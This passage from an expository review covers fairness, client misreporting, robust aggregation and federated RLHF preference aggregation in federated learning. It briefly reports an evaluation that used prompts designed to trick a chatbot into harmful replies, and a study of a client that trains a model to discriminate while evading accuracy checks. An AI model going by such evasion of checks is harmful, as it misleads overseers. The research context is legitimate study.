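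In *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021) choose their welfare rule explicitly. Their method first minimises a smooth version of the largest client loss. It then lowers the average loss without letting any client's loss rise above its level after the first stage. Because of this no-harm requirement, the second stage settles only what the egalitarian first stage leaves open. In the earlier example where a parameter y matters only to B, the first stage gives x = 5 and leaves y undecided, and the second sets y to 0.

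Both stages also limit the difference in the rate of positive predictions between groups of people within each client, which addresses some of the inequality that a client's average loss does not show. Cui and colleagues tested this on records from 11 hospitals, predicting which intensive-care stays would exceed a week. Tightening the limits reduced the largest gap between racial groups at any hospital from 0.20 to 0.05, while the lowest accuracy at any hospital fell from 62% to 60%.

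### What the experiments reward

Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods on three photo datasets, each divided among 100 clients. FedPCD had the highest average accuracy in all 18 configurations and the highest worst-10% accuracy in 17. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for the most uneven split and five clients per round.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-10% accuracy |
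|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.1 | 18.7 |
| FedMGDA+ | 39.4 | 16.1 |
| FedFV | 61.5 | 33.9 |
| FedPCD, best settings | 71.9 | 52.9 |

Most of FedPCD's advantage comes from its memory of past updates. With ten clients per round, worst-10% accuracy was 58.0% for the full method, 57.6% with τ set to zero, and 29.7% without the memory, about the same as FedAvg's 29.9%. The clients in this test also agree about what each photograph shows, so the gains are good evidence that the method trains better when few clients take part at a time, but weak evidence of how it would treat clients who want different answers. The convergence proof is also limited, because it assumes that throughout training some direction helps every client by a fixed margin. It concludes that every client's own gradient shrinks to zero, which is impossible if clients have a lasting conflict.

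FedMGDA+'s poor results contradict those of Hu and colleagues, who found that it had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10. Irshaid and colleagues tuned only how far its weights could move from the preset ones, while Hu and colleagues also tuned the server's step size. This may explain the difference, because the step size matters a great deal once every gradient has length one.

### A model for each client

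Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, train a shared model w as usual, but each client k also keeps a personal model v, which it chooses to minimise

F_k(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖².

This is the same penalty as in FedProx, except that the client keeps the resulting model for itself. At λ = 0 each client trains alone, and as λ grows the personal models approach the shared one. In the three-client example, with w = 1.6 and λ = 1, the personal models are 0.8 for A, 1.8 for B and 5.8 for C. Each personal model is halfway between the shared model and the client's target, so every client's loss falls by three quarters. C's loss drops from 35.28 to 8.82.

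With λ = 0 all three losses would be zero, but only because this example assumes that clients know their targets exactly. In the earlier setting, where clients estimate their means from n noisy samples, Ditto's best penalty is λ = μ_e/(nσ²), the noise in a client's own average divided by the variance between clients. A client should rely more on the shared model if it has little data, and more on its own model if it is unusual. With μ_e = 10, σ² = 1 and very many clients, the expected errors are as follows.

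| Samples | Best λ | Alone | Shared model | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Both clients do better with Ditto than with either alternative, so neither has to give anything up for the other. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten characters. Average accuracy was 62.8% for clients training alone, 80.4% for the shared model and 83.4% for Ditto. Ditto's accuracy also varied least between clients.

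Penalties of this kind suit clients whose ideal models are close together. When those models are far apart, *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) recommends grouping clients and training one model per group. In *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (2020), Ghosh, Yin and colleagues alternate between two steps. Each client picks whichever of several models has the lowest loss on its data, and the server then updates each model using only the clients that picked it. On adapted image benchmarks, this beat the alternatives by 5 to 8%. The method's guarantee requires good starting models, so the starting point matters here too.

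*Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) instead trains one shared model until it stops improving, then separates clients whose updates point in different directions. In the three-client example, updates from B and C point to the right of 1.6 and A's point to the left, so the method would group B with C. The data-weighted optimum for that pair is x = 4, which raises B's loss from 0.08 to 2. Grouping B with A would also have raised B's loss, to 0.89. Directions carry more information when a model has many parameters, but a client can still lose from a split that helps the others. The weighting problem also remains inside each group. In *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), for example, the server averages each group's models by data size.

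### When separate models cannot help

Separate models remove a conflict between clients if each client can act on its own model without affecting the others. This is true of phone keyboards and of Brännvall's two groups of clients with reshuffled digit labels, which did far better alone than with a shared model.

Even if each client can have its own model, clients that share a policy or a resource still need a rule for weighing their interests. Suppose A, B and C are regions, and x determines the age at which a national screening programme first invites patients. Three personal models would give the health ministry three recommendations for a single national age. The ministry could instead let each region set its own age, but then people with the same medical history would be treated differently depending on where they live, and a public service may owe them the same treatment. Similarly,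 if several hospitals draw on one pool of intensive-care beds, using a triage model fitted to one hospital's patients can leave fewer beds for the others.

### When the worst-off client has twenty examples

Personal models can also fail where clients don't disagree. Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, fine-tuned pretrained language models to classify news articles, tweets and sentences from medical abstracts. They ran 313 experiments, pairing each dataset with each of three pretrained models of similar size, one trained on general web text, one on tweets and one on medical abstracts. Most runs had ten clients, and in the most uneven splits the smallest client had about 20 training examples while the largest had several thousand. Clients trained only a final classifying layer and small components added to the pretrained model, which itself stayed fixed.

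The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Naseer and colleagues calculated each client's score over only the classes it held, but used test data from all clients. On its own test data alone, a client with examples of only one class could get a perfect score by always predicting that class. The table shows the worst client's score relative to a small network trained from scratch on the same split. Each dataset is paired with the pretrained model closest to it in subject.

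| Dataset | Local training only | Ditto, λ = 1 | FedAvg | Share of gap closed by Ditto at its best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | −0.584 | −0.520 | +0.124 | 12% |
| Tweets | −0.476 | −0.490 | +0.049 | 5% |
| Medical abstracts | −0.221 | −0.203 | +0.208 | 4% |

Ditto did little better than training alone, and raising λ from 0.1 to 10 changed the scores by less than 0.05. The formula for the best λ suggests that a client with 20 examples needs a strong penalty, so values above 10 might have closed more of the gap. The measure also favours the shared model because it tests clients on cases unlike their own. On each client's own held-out data, Ditto closed 0%, −22% and 23% of the gap, but these figures are very noisy because the smallest client had only two or three held-out examples.

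The smallest client's update was almost at right angles to the average update, with a mean cosine of 0.013. Naseer and colleagues therefore found no sign that the majority was overriding this client, and a method like FedFV would have had little conflict to remove. The client had too little data, which the other clients could supply.

The choice of pretrained model made a large difference to that client. On medical abstracts with FedAvg, the worst client gained 0.208 from the model pretrained on medical text and 0.140 from the general one, but lost 0.019 with the one pretrained on tweets. Replacing FedAvg with FedProx changed the best of these results by only 0.002. These results show that a server can disadvantage a client before it chooses any weights, by starting from a model that fits the client's text badly. Naseer and colleagues did not test minimax training or q-FFL, so we can't tell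 from their results whether the pretrained model matters more than the welfare rule.

A pretrained model's perplexity per word on the task's text, which takes little compute to measure, may predict this. Within each dataset, models with lower perplexity helped the worst client more, and the rank correlation over all nine pairs was −0.87. Naseer and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the predictor they had registered in advance missed its threshold. They then predicted that a fourth model would gain between 0.017 and 0.111 on the news data, and it gained 0.091. Those limits were the gains of the models with the next lower and next higher perplexity, so the test confirmed the fourth model's place in the order but not the size of its gain.

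## Can a client gain influence by misreporting?

The server never sees the clients' data, so it usually cannot check what they report. In the three-client example, FedAvg with data weights settles at x = 1.6, while client C wants 10. If C trains as if its target were 94, the weighted mean becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 94 = 10.

FedAvg relies on each client to report its data count and its update. Minimax training, q-FFL and TERM also rely on each client's reported loss. C can gain influence by falsifying any of these three reports.

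| Rule | Result if C is honest | What C does | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.6 | trains towards 94 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 1.6 | claims 90 data points instead of 10 | 5.33 |
| Minimax | 5 | trains towards 20 and reports losses to match | 10 |
| Minimax | 5 | adds 50 to its reported loss | 10 |
| TERM, α = 0.1 | 3.64 | adds 50 to its reported loss | 7.18 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 3.52 | adds 50 to its reported loss | 4.70 |

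A client that added 50 to its reported loss would gain no influence under FedAvg, because the server doesn't use the losses. The other three rules give a client more weight when the model seems to serve it badly, so a client can gain influence by appearing badly served. Hu and colleagues point out that a client with an inflated loss can completely take over minimax training, and that q-FFL has the same weakness in a milder form when q is small.

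C can also shift the model while reporting its loss truthfully. If it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to its data points, its average loss rises by 50 under every model, and the minimax model moves to x = 10. Minimising the largest regret would cancel the effect of the noise, which also raises C's lowest achievable loss by 50. But C could then claim that its lowest loss is still zero.

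Bargaining rules rely on outside options, which clients can also misstate. In the earlier example, C would have a loss of 30 on its own. It could pull the bargain towards its target by claiming a slightly lower loss, but if it claimed less than about 28.5, no model would satisfy everyone, so the lie is risky.

A client can have reason to misreport its gradients without wishing to harm the others. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that differences in the clients' data are enough to create this incentive. In its example, four clients have quadratic losses, and the average loss is lowest at x = 5/4. The first client's own loss is lowest at x = 0, so it triples the gradients it reports. This moves the result to 15/16 and reduces the client's loss from 1.56 to 0.88. Two other clients' losses also fall, but the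 fourth's rises from 3.69 to 5.39, and the average loss increases.

### What happens if everyone exaggerates

A and B can exaggerate too. Suppose reported targets must lie between −100 and 100, and the clients keep adjusting their reports until none can gain by changing its own report. With equal weights, A reports −100, C reports 100 and B reports 6, so the average is 2. With data weights, B and C both report 100 and A reports about −67, so the weighted average is 0. C's loss is then 50, compared with 35.28 if every client reports honestly.

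These two results are medians of the true targets, one taken over clients and the other over data points. The middle client wants 2, and the middle data point belongs to A, which wants 0. A server could take the median from the start and get the same models without any client having to misreport.

A rule is strategyproof if no client can get a result it prefers by misreporting its target, whatever the others report. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median has this property in one dimension. C's target is 10, which is above the median of 2. If C reports any other number above 2, the median doesn't change, and if C reports a number below 2, the median moves further from 10. The same reasoning applies to a client below the median, and a client at the median already has the result it wants.

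With an even number of clients, whether a client can gain by misreporting depends on how the rule chooses between the two middle values. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two voters who want 0 and 1. If the rule picks the midpoint of their reports, the first voter can report −1 and get 0 instead of 0.5. Moulin solved this by adding a fictitious voter so that there is always a single middle value.

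The median protects only against false targets. If the server weights clients by their number of data points, C can move the median from 0 to 2 by claiming 31 data points, and to 10 by claiming 91. If the server counts each client equally, C can move the median to 10 by registering three times.

Exaggeration fails because the median depends only on the order of the targets. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how much a client loses. If C wanted 1,000 instead of 10, the median by client would still be 2. With squared losses, the median therefore gives lower utilitarian welfare than the mean. The average loss per client is 11.3 at the median of 2, compared with 9.3 at the mean of 4. The data-weighted average loss is 5.6 at the weighted median of 0, compared with 4.32 at the weighted mean of 1.6. If each client's loss were its distance from its target, the median would be the utilitarian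 choice.

### Models with many parameters

The geometric median extends the idea to many dimensions. It is the point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the clients' targets. It is as if each client pulled on the model with the same force, however far away its target, until the pulls cancelled. Hu and colleagues counter inflated updates by scaling each one to length one, which has this effect if the weights are equal and each client's loss is half the squared distance between the model and that client's target.

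A minority of clients can't move the geometric median wherever they like, as a single client can with an average. But the geometric median is not strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters, one of them very far away, in which a voter who reports honestly ends up as much as 1.15 times as far from its target as it would with its best lie. They also prove that this ratio has no finite upper bound across all cases.

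The outlook is better when there are many voters and their targets come independently from a smooth distribution. The ratio then has a limit, which depends on how sharply the sum of distances curves in different directions around the median. If the curvature is equal in all directions, lying gains nothing. If the largest curvature is four times the smallest, the limit is at least 1.25, and at a hundred times it is at least 5.05. Curvature is uneven when voters disagree widely on some dimensions and agree closely on others. In the constructions behind these results, the best lie is to report a target closer to the dimensions on which the others are most divided. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which everyone does this and the vote comes to reflect only the most polarised dimensions. They note that rescaling the dimensions first can reduce the incentive, but leave open how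 to compute the right scale.

Another option is to take the median of each parameter separately. This is strategyproof for individuals, but not for groups, if each client wants every parameter as close as possible to its own target. The separate medians can also make no sense together. If three voters each want the whole budget to go to a different project, the median for every project is zero, while the geometric median gives each project a third. The strategyproofness guarantee probably means little for a neural network, where the best value of one parameter depends on the others.

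### Paying for honesty

A server can also keep averaging the reports but penalize misreporting. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder case, in which clients are competing firms that each want a good estimate for themselves and bad ones for their rivals. Each firm can distort its report and then correct the server's average for its own distortion. Without a penalty, no equilibrium with finite distortions exists, because as long as any firm relies on the average at all, its rivals gain by distorting their reports further.

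One remedy is to charge each client a penalty proportional to the squared difference between its report and the average report, and to share the proceeds among the other clients. With N clients, honest reporting is an equilibrium if the constant of proportionality exceeds 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three clients and 1/80 for ten. Honest clients expect to pay nothing on balance.

If payments aren't possible, the server can deter misreporting by adding more noise to the estimate it sends a client the further that client's report was from the average. Dorner and colleagues later corrected their theorem about this method, after an attempt to formalise the paper with a language model exposed a missing assumption. The theorem holds only if every client gives the shared estimate some minimum weight, because a client that ignores the estimate doesn't care how noisy it is and can distort its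 reports without limit.

Chakarov and colleagues address clients who merely want different models. In each round, a client pays an amount proportional to the squared length of its update minus the average squared length of the others' updates. In simulations on handwritten characters, tweets and lines from Shakespeare, one of three clients scaled up its gradients. Large enough payments made scaling unprofitable, including under FedAvg and when the server used a median. On the tweets, scaling gained the client very little even without payments.

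Both payment rules penalize honest clients with unusual data. Suppose that A, B and C honestly report 0, 2 and 10, and the server takes the plain average, 4. The squared differences from the average are 16, 4 and 36. Under Dorner and colleagues' rule with a constant of one, C pays 26 units, of which A receives 4 and B receives 22. Chakarov and colleagues' rule gives the same payments in a round that starts at x = 4. C has to compensate the other two even though it already has the highest loss of the three.

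Dorner and colleagues' theory avoids this problem by assuming that clients cannot tell in advance whether their data are unusual. In their handwriting experiment, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 in total, while strong noise from a third of the writers raised the loss by 0.042. Dorner and colleagues warn that clients who expect to be outliers may stay away, even though their data may be the most useful to the model. They recommend the scheme only for firms.

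Other mechanisms reward good reports instead. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025), the server compares each client's submission with the others' and gives the client less of the others' data if they match poorly. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes payments for reports such as the direction in which a parameter should move. It assumes that each report answers a question with one true answer, and that clients receive signals about that answer. If clients want different answers, paying for agreement may reward those who side with the majority.

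### Filters that remove honest minorities

Many servers limit the influence of updates that look suspicious. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, and robust aggregation rules are meant to work despite a certain number of such clients. Some rules use medians, and others discard the updates furthest from the rest. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) notes that distance-based filters generally rely on clients having similar data, so they do not suit clients whose data differ.

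*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a better filter can't remove the conflict between resisting false reports and counting every honest client. A rule is robust to f bad clients out of n if, for every group of n − f clients, its result differs from that group's average by at most a fixed multiple of the variance within the group. Suppose that seven of ten clients report 0 and three report 1. A rule that is robust to three bad clients must return exactly 0, because the seven could be the only honest ones and there is no variance among them. If all ten are honest, the right average is 0.3, but the server receives the same ten numbers, so the rule still returns 0 and ignores three honest clients.

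Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on real divisions of medical data among four to six hospitals or regions. When clients were not weighted by size, rules based on medians, trimming or clipping gave less influence to whichever client had the most atypical updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest client, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the data. For breast cancer and skin lesions, larger institutions tended to lose influence, so these rules do not always disadvantage small clients.

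Weighting by size created another problem because one centre held 53.4% of the skin images and so determined the weighted median and geometric median by itself. In the same way, A's 60% of the data puts the median by data point at 0.

To measure the effect of excluding a hospital, Malkani also trained without it and compared the result with an attack by that hospital. When the largest skin centre attacked, the rules that ignored size lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy because its honest data were missing, and 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack itself. The rules that depended on size lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack. A filter can therefore be worth using even though it removes useful data, if there is a real possibility that a large client will attack.

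### Limiting influence while keeping fairness weights

Two methods from 2026 are meant to combine protection against bad clients with fairness. In both, fairness concerns whether the model's predictions treat groups, such as men and women, alike, not how well the model serves each client.

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, consider a lender that trains its model to discriminate while keeping it accurate, so that accuracy checks don't catch it. Each client reports a bias score between 0 and 1, which is the difference between two groups in how often the model correctly identifies people with a positive outcome. The server weights each client in proportion to η − score, where η is slightly above 1, so a higher score always means less weight, but no client's weight reaches zero. The server also limits the length of every update, because an attacker could otherwise make up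 for a low weight with a larger update.

The tests of Fairis used three clients, one of them an attacker, so equal weighting would give the attacker a weight of 0.333. On Taiwanese credit data, Fairis reduced the attacker's weight to 0.198 for a mild attack and 0.152 for a stronger one, cuts of 41% and 54%. The attacker's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of normal. On American census data, the attacker received slightly more than a third of the weight in all but the strongest attack, because the honest clients' models were even more biased than its own. Reducing the attacker's weight did not reliably make the honest clients' models fairer.

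Trivedi and colleagues assume that clients report their bias scores honestly, so Fairis protects against a client that manipulates its training but not against one that also misreports its score. Even honest scores can be misleading, as in the paper's example where every client's score is 0 but the score on the pooled data is 0.98.

*Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) describes a method that does not rely on reported scores. Each client sends the server a substitute dataset once, and should process it to remove bias before sending it. The server also holds a trusted sample of 0.5% of each client's original training data. It searches for client weights that make a model trained on the weighted substitutes accurate and fair on the trusted sample.

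The table compares this with simple pooling and with FedASL, which favours clients whose losses are near the median. Each cell gives the difference in the rate of positive predictions between two groups, then the accuracy. The tasks are to predict who passes the bar exam and who has a prestigious occupation.

| Task | Unreliable clients | Pooling | FedASL | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
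| Bar exam | 20% | 0.147 / 88.2% | 0.040 / 85.2% | 0.037 / 84.5% |
| Bar exam | 60% | 0.313 / 88.6% | 0.495 / 87.9% | 0.040 / 84.7% |
| Occupation | 20% | 0.080 / 77.2% | 0.061 / 77.1% | 0.052 / 76.9% |
| Occupation | 60% | 0.139 / 77.8% | 0.209 / 78.6% | 0.044 / 76.8% |

When most clients are unreliable, the median loss is that of an unreliable client, so FedASL favours unreliable clients. The new method still works because its trusted sample doesn't depend on most clients being reliable. It reduced accuracy by up to four points here, and by about seven when Wu and colleagues used a different measure of fairness on the bar exam data. Clients must also let the server hold some of their real records, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

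The unreliable clients in these tests sent their original data without removing the bias, and did not try to get around the defence. Wu and colleagues also divided each dataset evenly and at random among five clients, so no honest client had unusual data that could have led the method to treat it as unreliable.

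## What follows when clients disagree about values as well as data?

So far the clients have mostly wanted accurate predictions. A language model that gives advice also has principals, the people or groups on whose behalf a developer trains it, and they may want it to behave differently. Two groups can agree on every fact about assisted dying and still want different replies to someone who asks about it. With more data, the server could estimate more precisely what each group wants, but the groups would still disagree.

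Developers usually teach a model such preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score replies. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In the federated version, each group keeps its preference data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses the following procedure.

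1. The server has its model answer a batch of questions and sends the answers to every group.
2. Each group scores the answers with a reward model that draws on the group's private data.
3. The groups send back only the scores.
4. The server merges the scores for each answer into a single reward and updates the model.

The groups don't train copies of the language model, so client drift doesn't occur at this stage. The server still needs a rule for merging, but it merges scores instead of parameters.

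### One reply for two groups

Suppose the model must give one of three replies. Group 1 makes up 70% of the users and group 2 makes up 30%.

| Reply | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Weighted average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average selects X, the majority's favourite. The minimum and the Nash product both select Y, which each group ranks between its favourite and its worst reply.

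Tripling group 2's scores to 0, 1.5 and 3 doesn't change the group's ranking of the replies or the relative gaps between them. The weighted averages become 0.70, 0.87 and 0.90, so the average selects Z. The Nash product for Y triples and the other two stay at zero, so the Nash rule still selects Y.

Adding a constant has the opposite effect. If we add 1 to all of group 2's original scores, every weighted average rises by 0.3 and X still wins. But the Nash products become 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minimums become 1, 0.6 and 0, so both rules switch from Y to X. The average therefore depends on the unit of each group's scores, the Nash product depends on their zero point, and the minimum in general depends on both.

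### What a reward model can measure

Comparisons between replies do not settle the zero, and they settle the unit only with an extra assumption. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a person prefers reply y₂ to reply y₁ with probability

σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a rule for merging the groups' scores for each reply must be a weighted sum if it is to rank the replies the same way whatever constants the reward models contain. This rules out the minimum and the Nash product.

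The proof covers only rules that use a reply's own scores. Nash's original solution instead uses each party's gain over a disagreement point, or fallback. That gain is a difference between two scores, which can be estimated from comparisons. The groups would have to agree on a fallback, such as a polite refusal, but the server could then subtract the refusal's score from every other score, and the constants would cancel.

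Under the formula, a score gap of 1 always means that people choose the better reply 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. This gives groups a common unit only if they all choose with the same amount of noise, as Shirali and colleagues assume. If group 2 picks Z over X in 95% of comparisons instead of 73%, its estimated scores triple, and the weighted average switches from X to Z. Its members may care more about the answer than group 1's do, but they may also just read more carefully or agree more with one another.

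Developers can rescale the scores to a common convention, but this doesn't measure how much anyone cares. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation makes any two reward functions identical if they differ only in their zero point and unit. Rescaling would therefore remove a threefold difference between clients' scores whether it was accidental or reflected how much they cared.

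*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proposes a different convention, which sets each individual's worst available option to 0 and best to 1, then adds up the scores. The scores in the table already have this form. For two groups of equal size, the sums are 1 for X, 1.1 for Y and 1 for Z, so Y wins. Suppose the model could also give an insulting reply W, which group 1 scores at 0 and group 2 at −4. After rescaling, group 2's scores for X, Y and Z become 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the sums become 1.8, 1.5 and 1. Adding a reply that nobody wants has changed the winner from Y to X. A second version of the convention rescales over every conceivable option, so the result no longer depends on which options are available, but someone has to decide which options count as conceivable.

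### Pooling everyone's comparisons

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons without separating groups. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, this applies an implicit aggregation rule to whoever supplied the labels. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified the rule as Borda count. With enough data, the reward model ranks replies by the probability that a random person prefers each one to a random alternative.

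If everyone always picks the reply they score higher, X wins 70% of its comparisons, Y wins 50% and Z wins 30%. The pooled reward model then ranks X first, however strongly group 2 feels. If group 2 cares three times as much, Z has an average utility of 0.90 and X only 0.70. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the actual one, which here is 1.29. When choices are noisy, the comparisons reflect some of the intensity, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently. With Bradley–Terry noise and the tripled scores, the pooled model ranks Y first, although Z has the highest average utility.

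Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. Most users then have slightly less to read, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

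Borda counts don't always favour a majority. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The pooled model ranks medium summaries first, although short and long ones both have a higher average reward. The ranking also depends on which replies the annotators saw. In another of their examples, raising one reply's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

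No algorithm can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. If we multiply every reward in a population by 100, then add indifferent people until only one person in a hundred has an opinion, the average reward for each reply stays the same, but nearly all the comparisons are now made at random. Populations with quite different best replies can therefore produce almost identical data.

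The server can avoid this problem if it knows which group made each comparison. Federated feedback provides this information because each group scores the answers separately. Groups keep their data apart for privacy, but this also preserves the information, which pooling would destroy. Each group's reward model still pools its members' comparisons, so the same problem occurs on a smaller scale within the group.

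#### Early alternatives to pooling

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on a dataset in which some comparisons favour helpful replies and others favour harmless ones. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, and 25.1% for the pooled model. They then trained a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each reply, and rated replies by a score near the bottom of that distribution. This is close to an egalitarian rule, but it doesn't require anyone to label the groups. Compared with the pooled model, it reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

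*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the egalitarian rule explicitly. The method assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, and retrains each model on the users assigned to it. Each step of language model training then uses the rewards of the group with the lowest average score.

They also measured how accurately a single reward model predicted a minority's choices. With two equally large groups, its accuracy for the second group was 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42.0%, so more often than not the model favoured the reply that the minority had rejected.

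The gains from the egalitarian rule itself were smaller. On one pair of simulated groups, replies from the MaxMin model beat the original model's replies 55.6% of the time by the second group's standards. The figure for a single reward model was 45.0% when that group was outnumbered ten to one in training, and 52.6% when the groups were equal. The equal-group figure is the fairer comparison because the MaxMin model also learned from equal groups. With 50 test prompts, a difference of three percentage points amounts to one or two replies. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the replies.

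### What the federated evaluations found

Srewa and colleagues ran their 2025 evaluation on GlobalQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys. Each country was one client, but they do not report the number of countries. The language model, Gemma-2-2B, gave a single answer to each question for all countries, either as a probability for each option or as a ranking of the options. A country's score measured how closely this answer matched the predicted responses of its population.

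The predictions came from PluralLLM, a small network that the groups had already trained together with FedAvg. FedAvg's weighting could therefore have made the scores more accurate for some countries than for others before the server merged them.

The evaluation compared the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule. Under the adaptive rule, the server keeps a running average h_g of each group's past scores, between 0 and 1, and gives the group a weight proportional to

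exp((1 − h_g)/0.1).

A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. TERM with a tilt of 10 would produce the same weights if the loss were 1 − h_g. The server then takes the logarithm of the mean of exp(weight × score) over the groups, which is close to a weighted average when there are many groups and the weights are small. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server switches to the plain average.

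When the model predicted probabilities, the choice of rule made little difference. With one of the reward measures, the distance between the model's predictions and the population's answers for the worst-served country was 0.06 under all four rules, where 0 is a perfect match. With another, the maximum rule did best for the worst-served country, at 0.05 compared with 0.07 for both the minimum and the adaptive rule. The maximum rule rewards the best-served country, which should hurt the others if they want something different, so the conflict between countries was probably mild. Srewa and colleagues also suspect that these surveys make alignment across groups relatively easy.

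For rankings, the score is the share of options that the model puts in the right place, with more weight on the top places.

| Rule | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score, but the worst-served country scored slightly lower under it than under plain averaging. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the worst country's score, but its table lists that figure as the average. The claim that the adaptive rule is fairer rests on a fairness index, which was 0.95 for the adaptive rule and 0.92 for plain averaging. The index equals 1 whenever all groups have the same score, however low, so lowering the scores of better-served groups can raise it even if no group gains.

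#### APPA

*APPA*, the April 2026 follow-up by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, keeps the adaptive rule but leaves it on for longer. It adds two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and a second survey, OpinionQA, whose groups are Americans who share a religion, income bracket, political leaning or similar trait. The paper plots separate results for eight countries and eight American groups. The table gives the average score over all groups and then the worst group's score on the ranking task.

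| Survey and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| GlobalQA, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| GlobalQA, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| OpinionQA, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
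| OpinionQA, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. The largest gain is in the first GlobalQA row, where the score rises from 0.359 to 0.461. The gains in the other two GlobalQA rows are 17% and 22%, and on OpinionQA they range from 2% to 10%. When the models predicted probabilities on GlobalQA, the gain was about 4% for Gemma and Llama and 15% for Qwen.

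The 28% is also largely due to how badly averaging did. Before this training, Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country, so APPA's improvement on the original model is 6%. Averaging left at least one country worse off than the original model had.

APPA has a higher average score than averaging in five of the six rows, so some of its advantage probably comes from easier optimisation, as with several fairness methods in earlier sections.

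The minimum rule can also select a model that every group likes less, because the server takes the minimum separately for each question. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2 on one question, and the reverse on another, while a second model scores 0.4 for both groups on both questions. Each group averages 0.5 under the first model and 0.4 under the second, so both would choose the first. But the minimum on each question is 0.1 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, so the rule selects the second. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by comparing the groups' average scores, and APPA mostly avoids it by setting its weights from each group's history.

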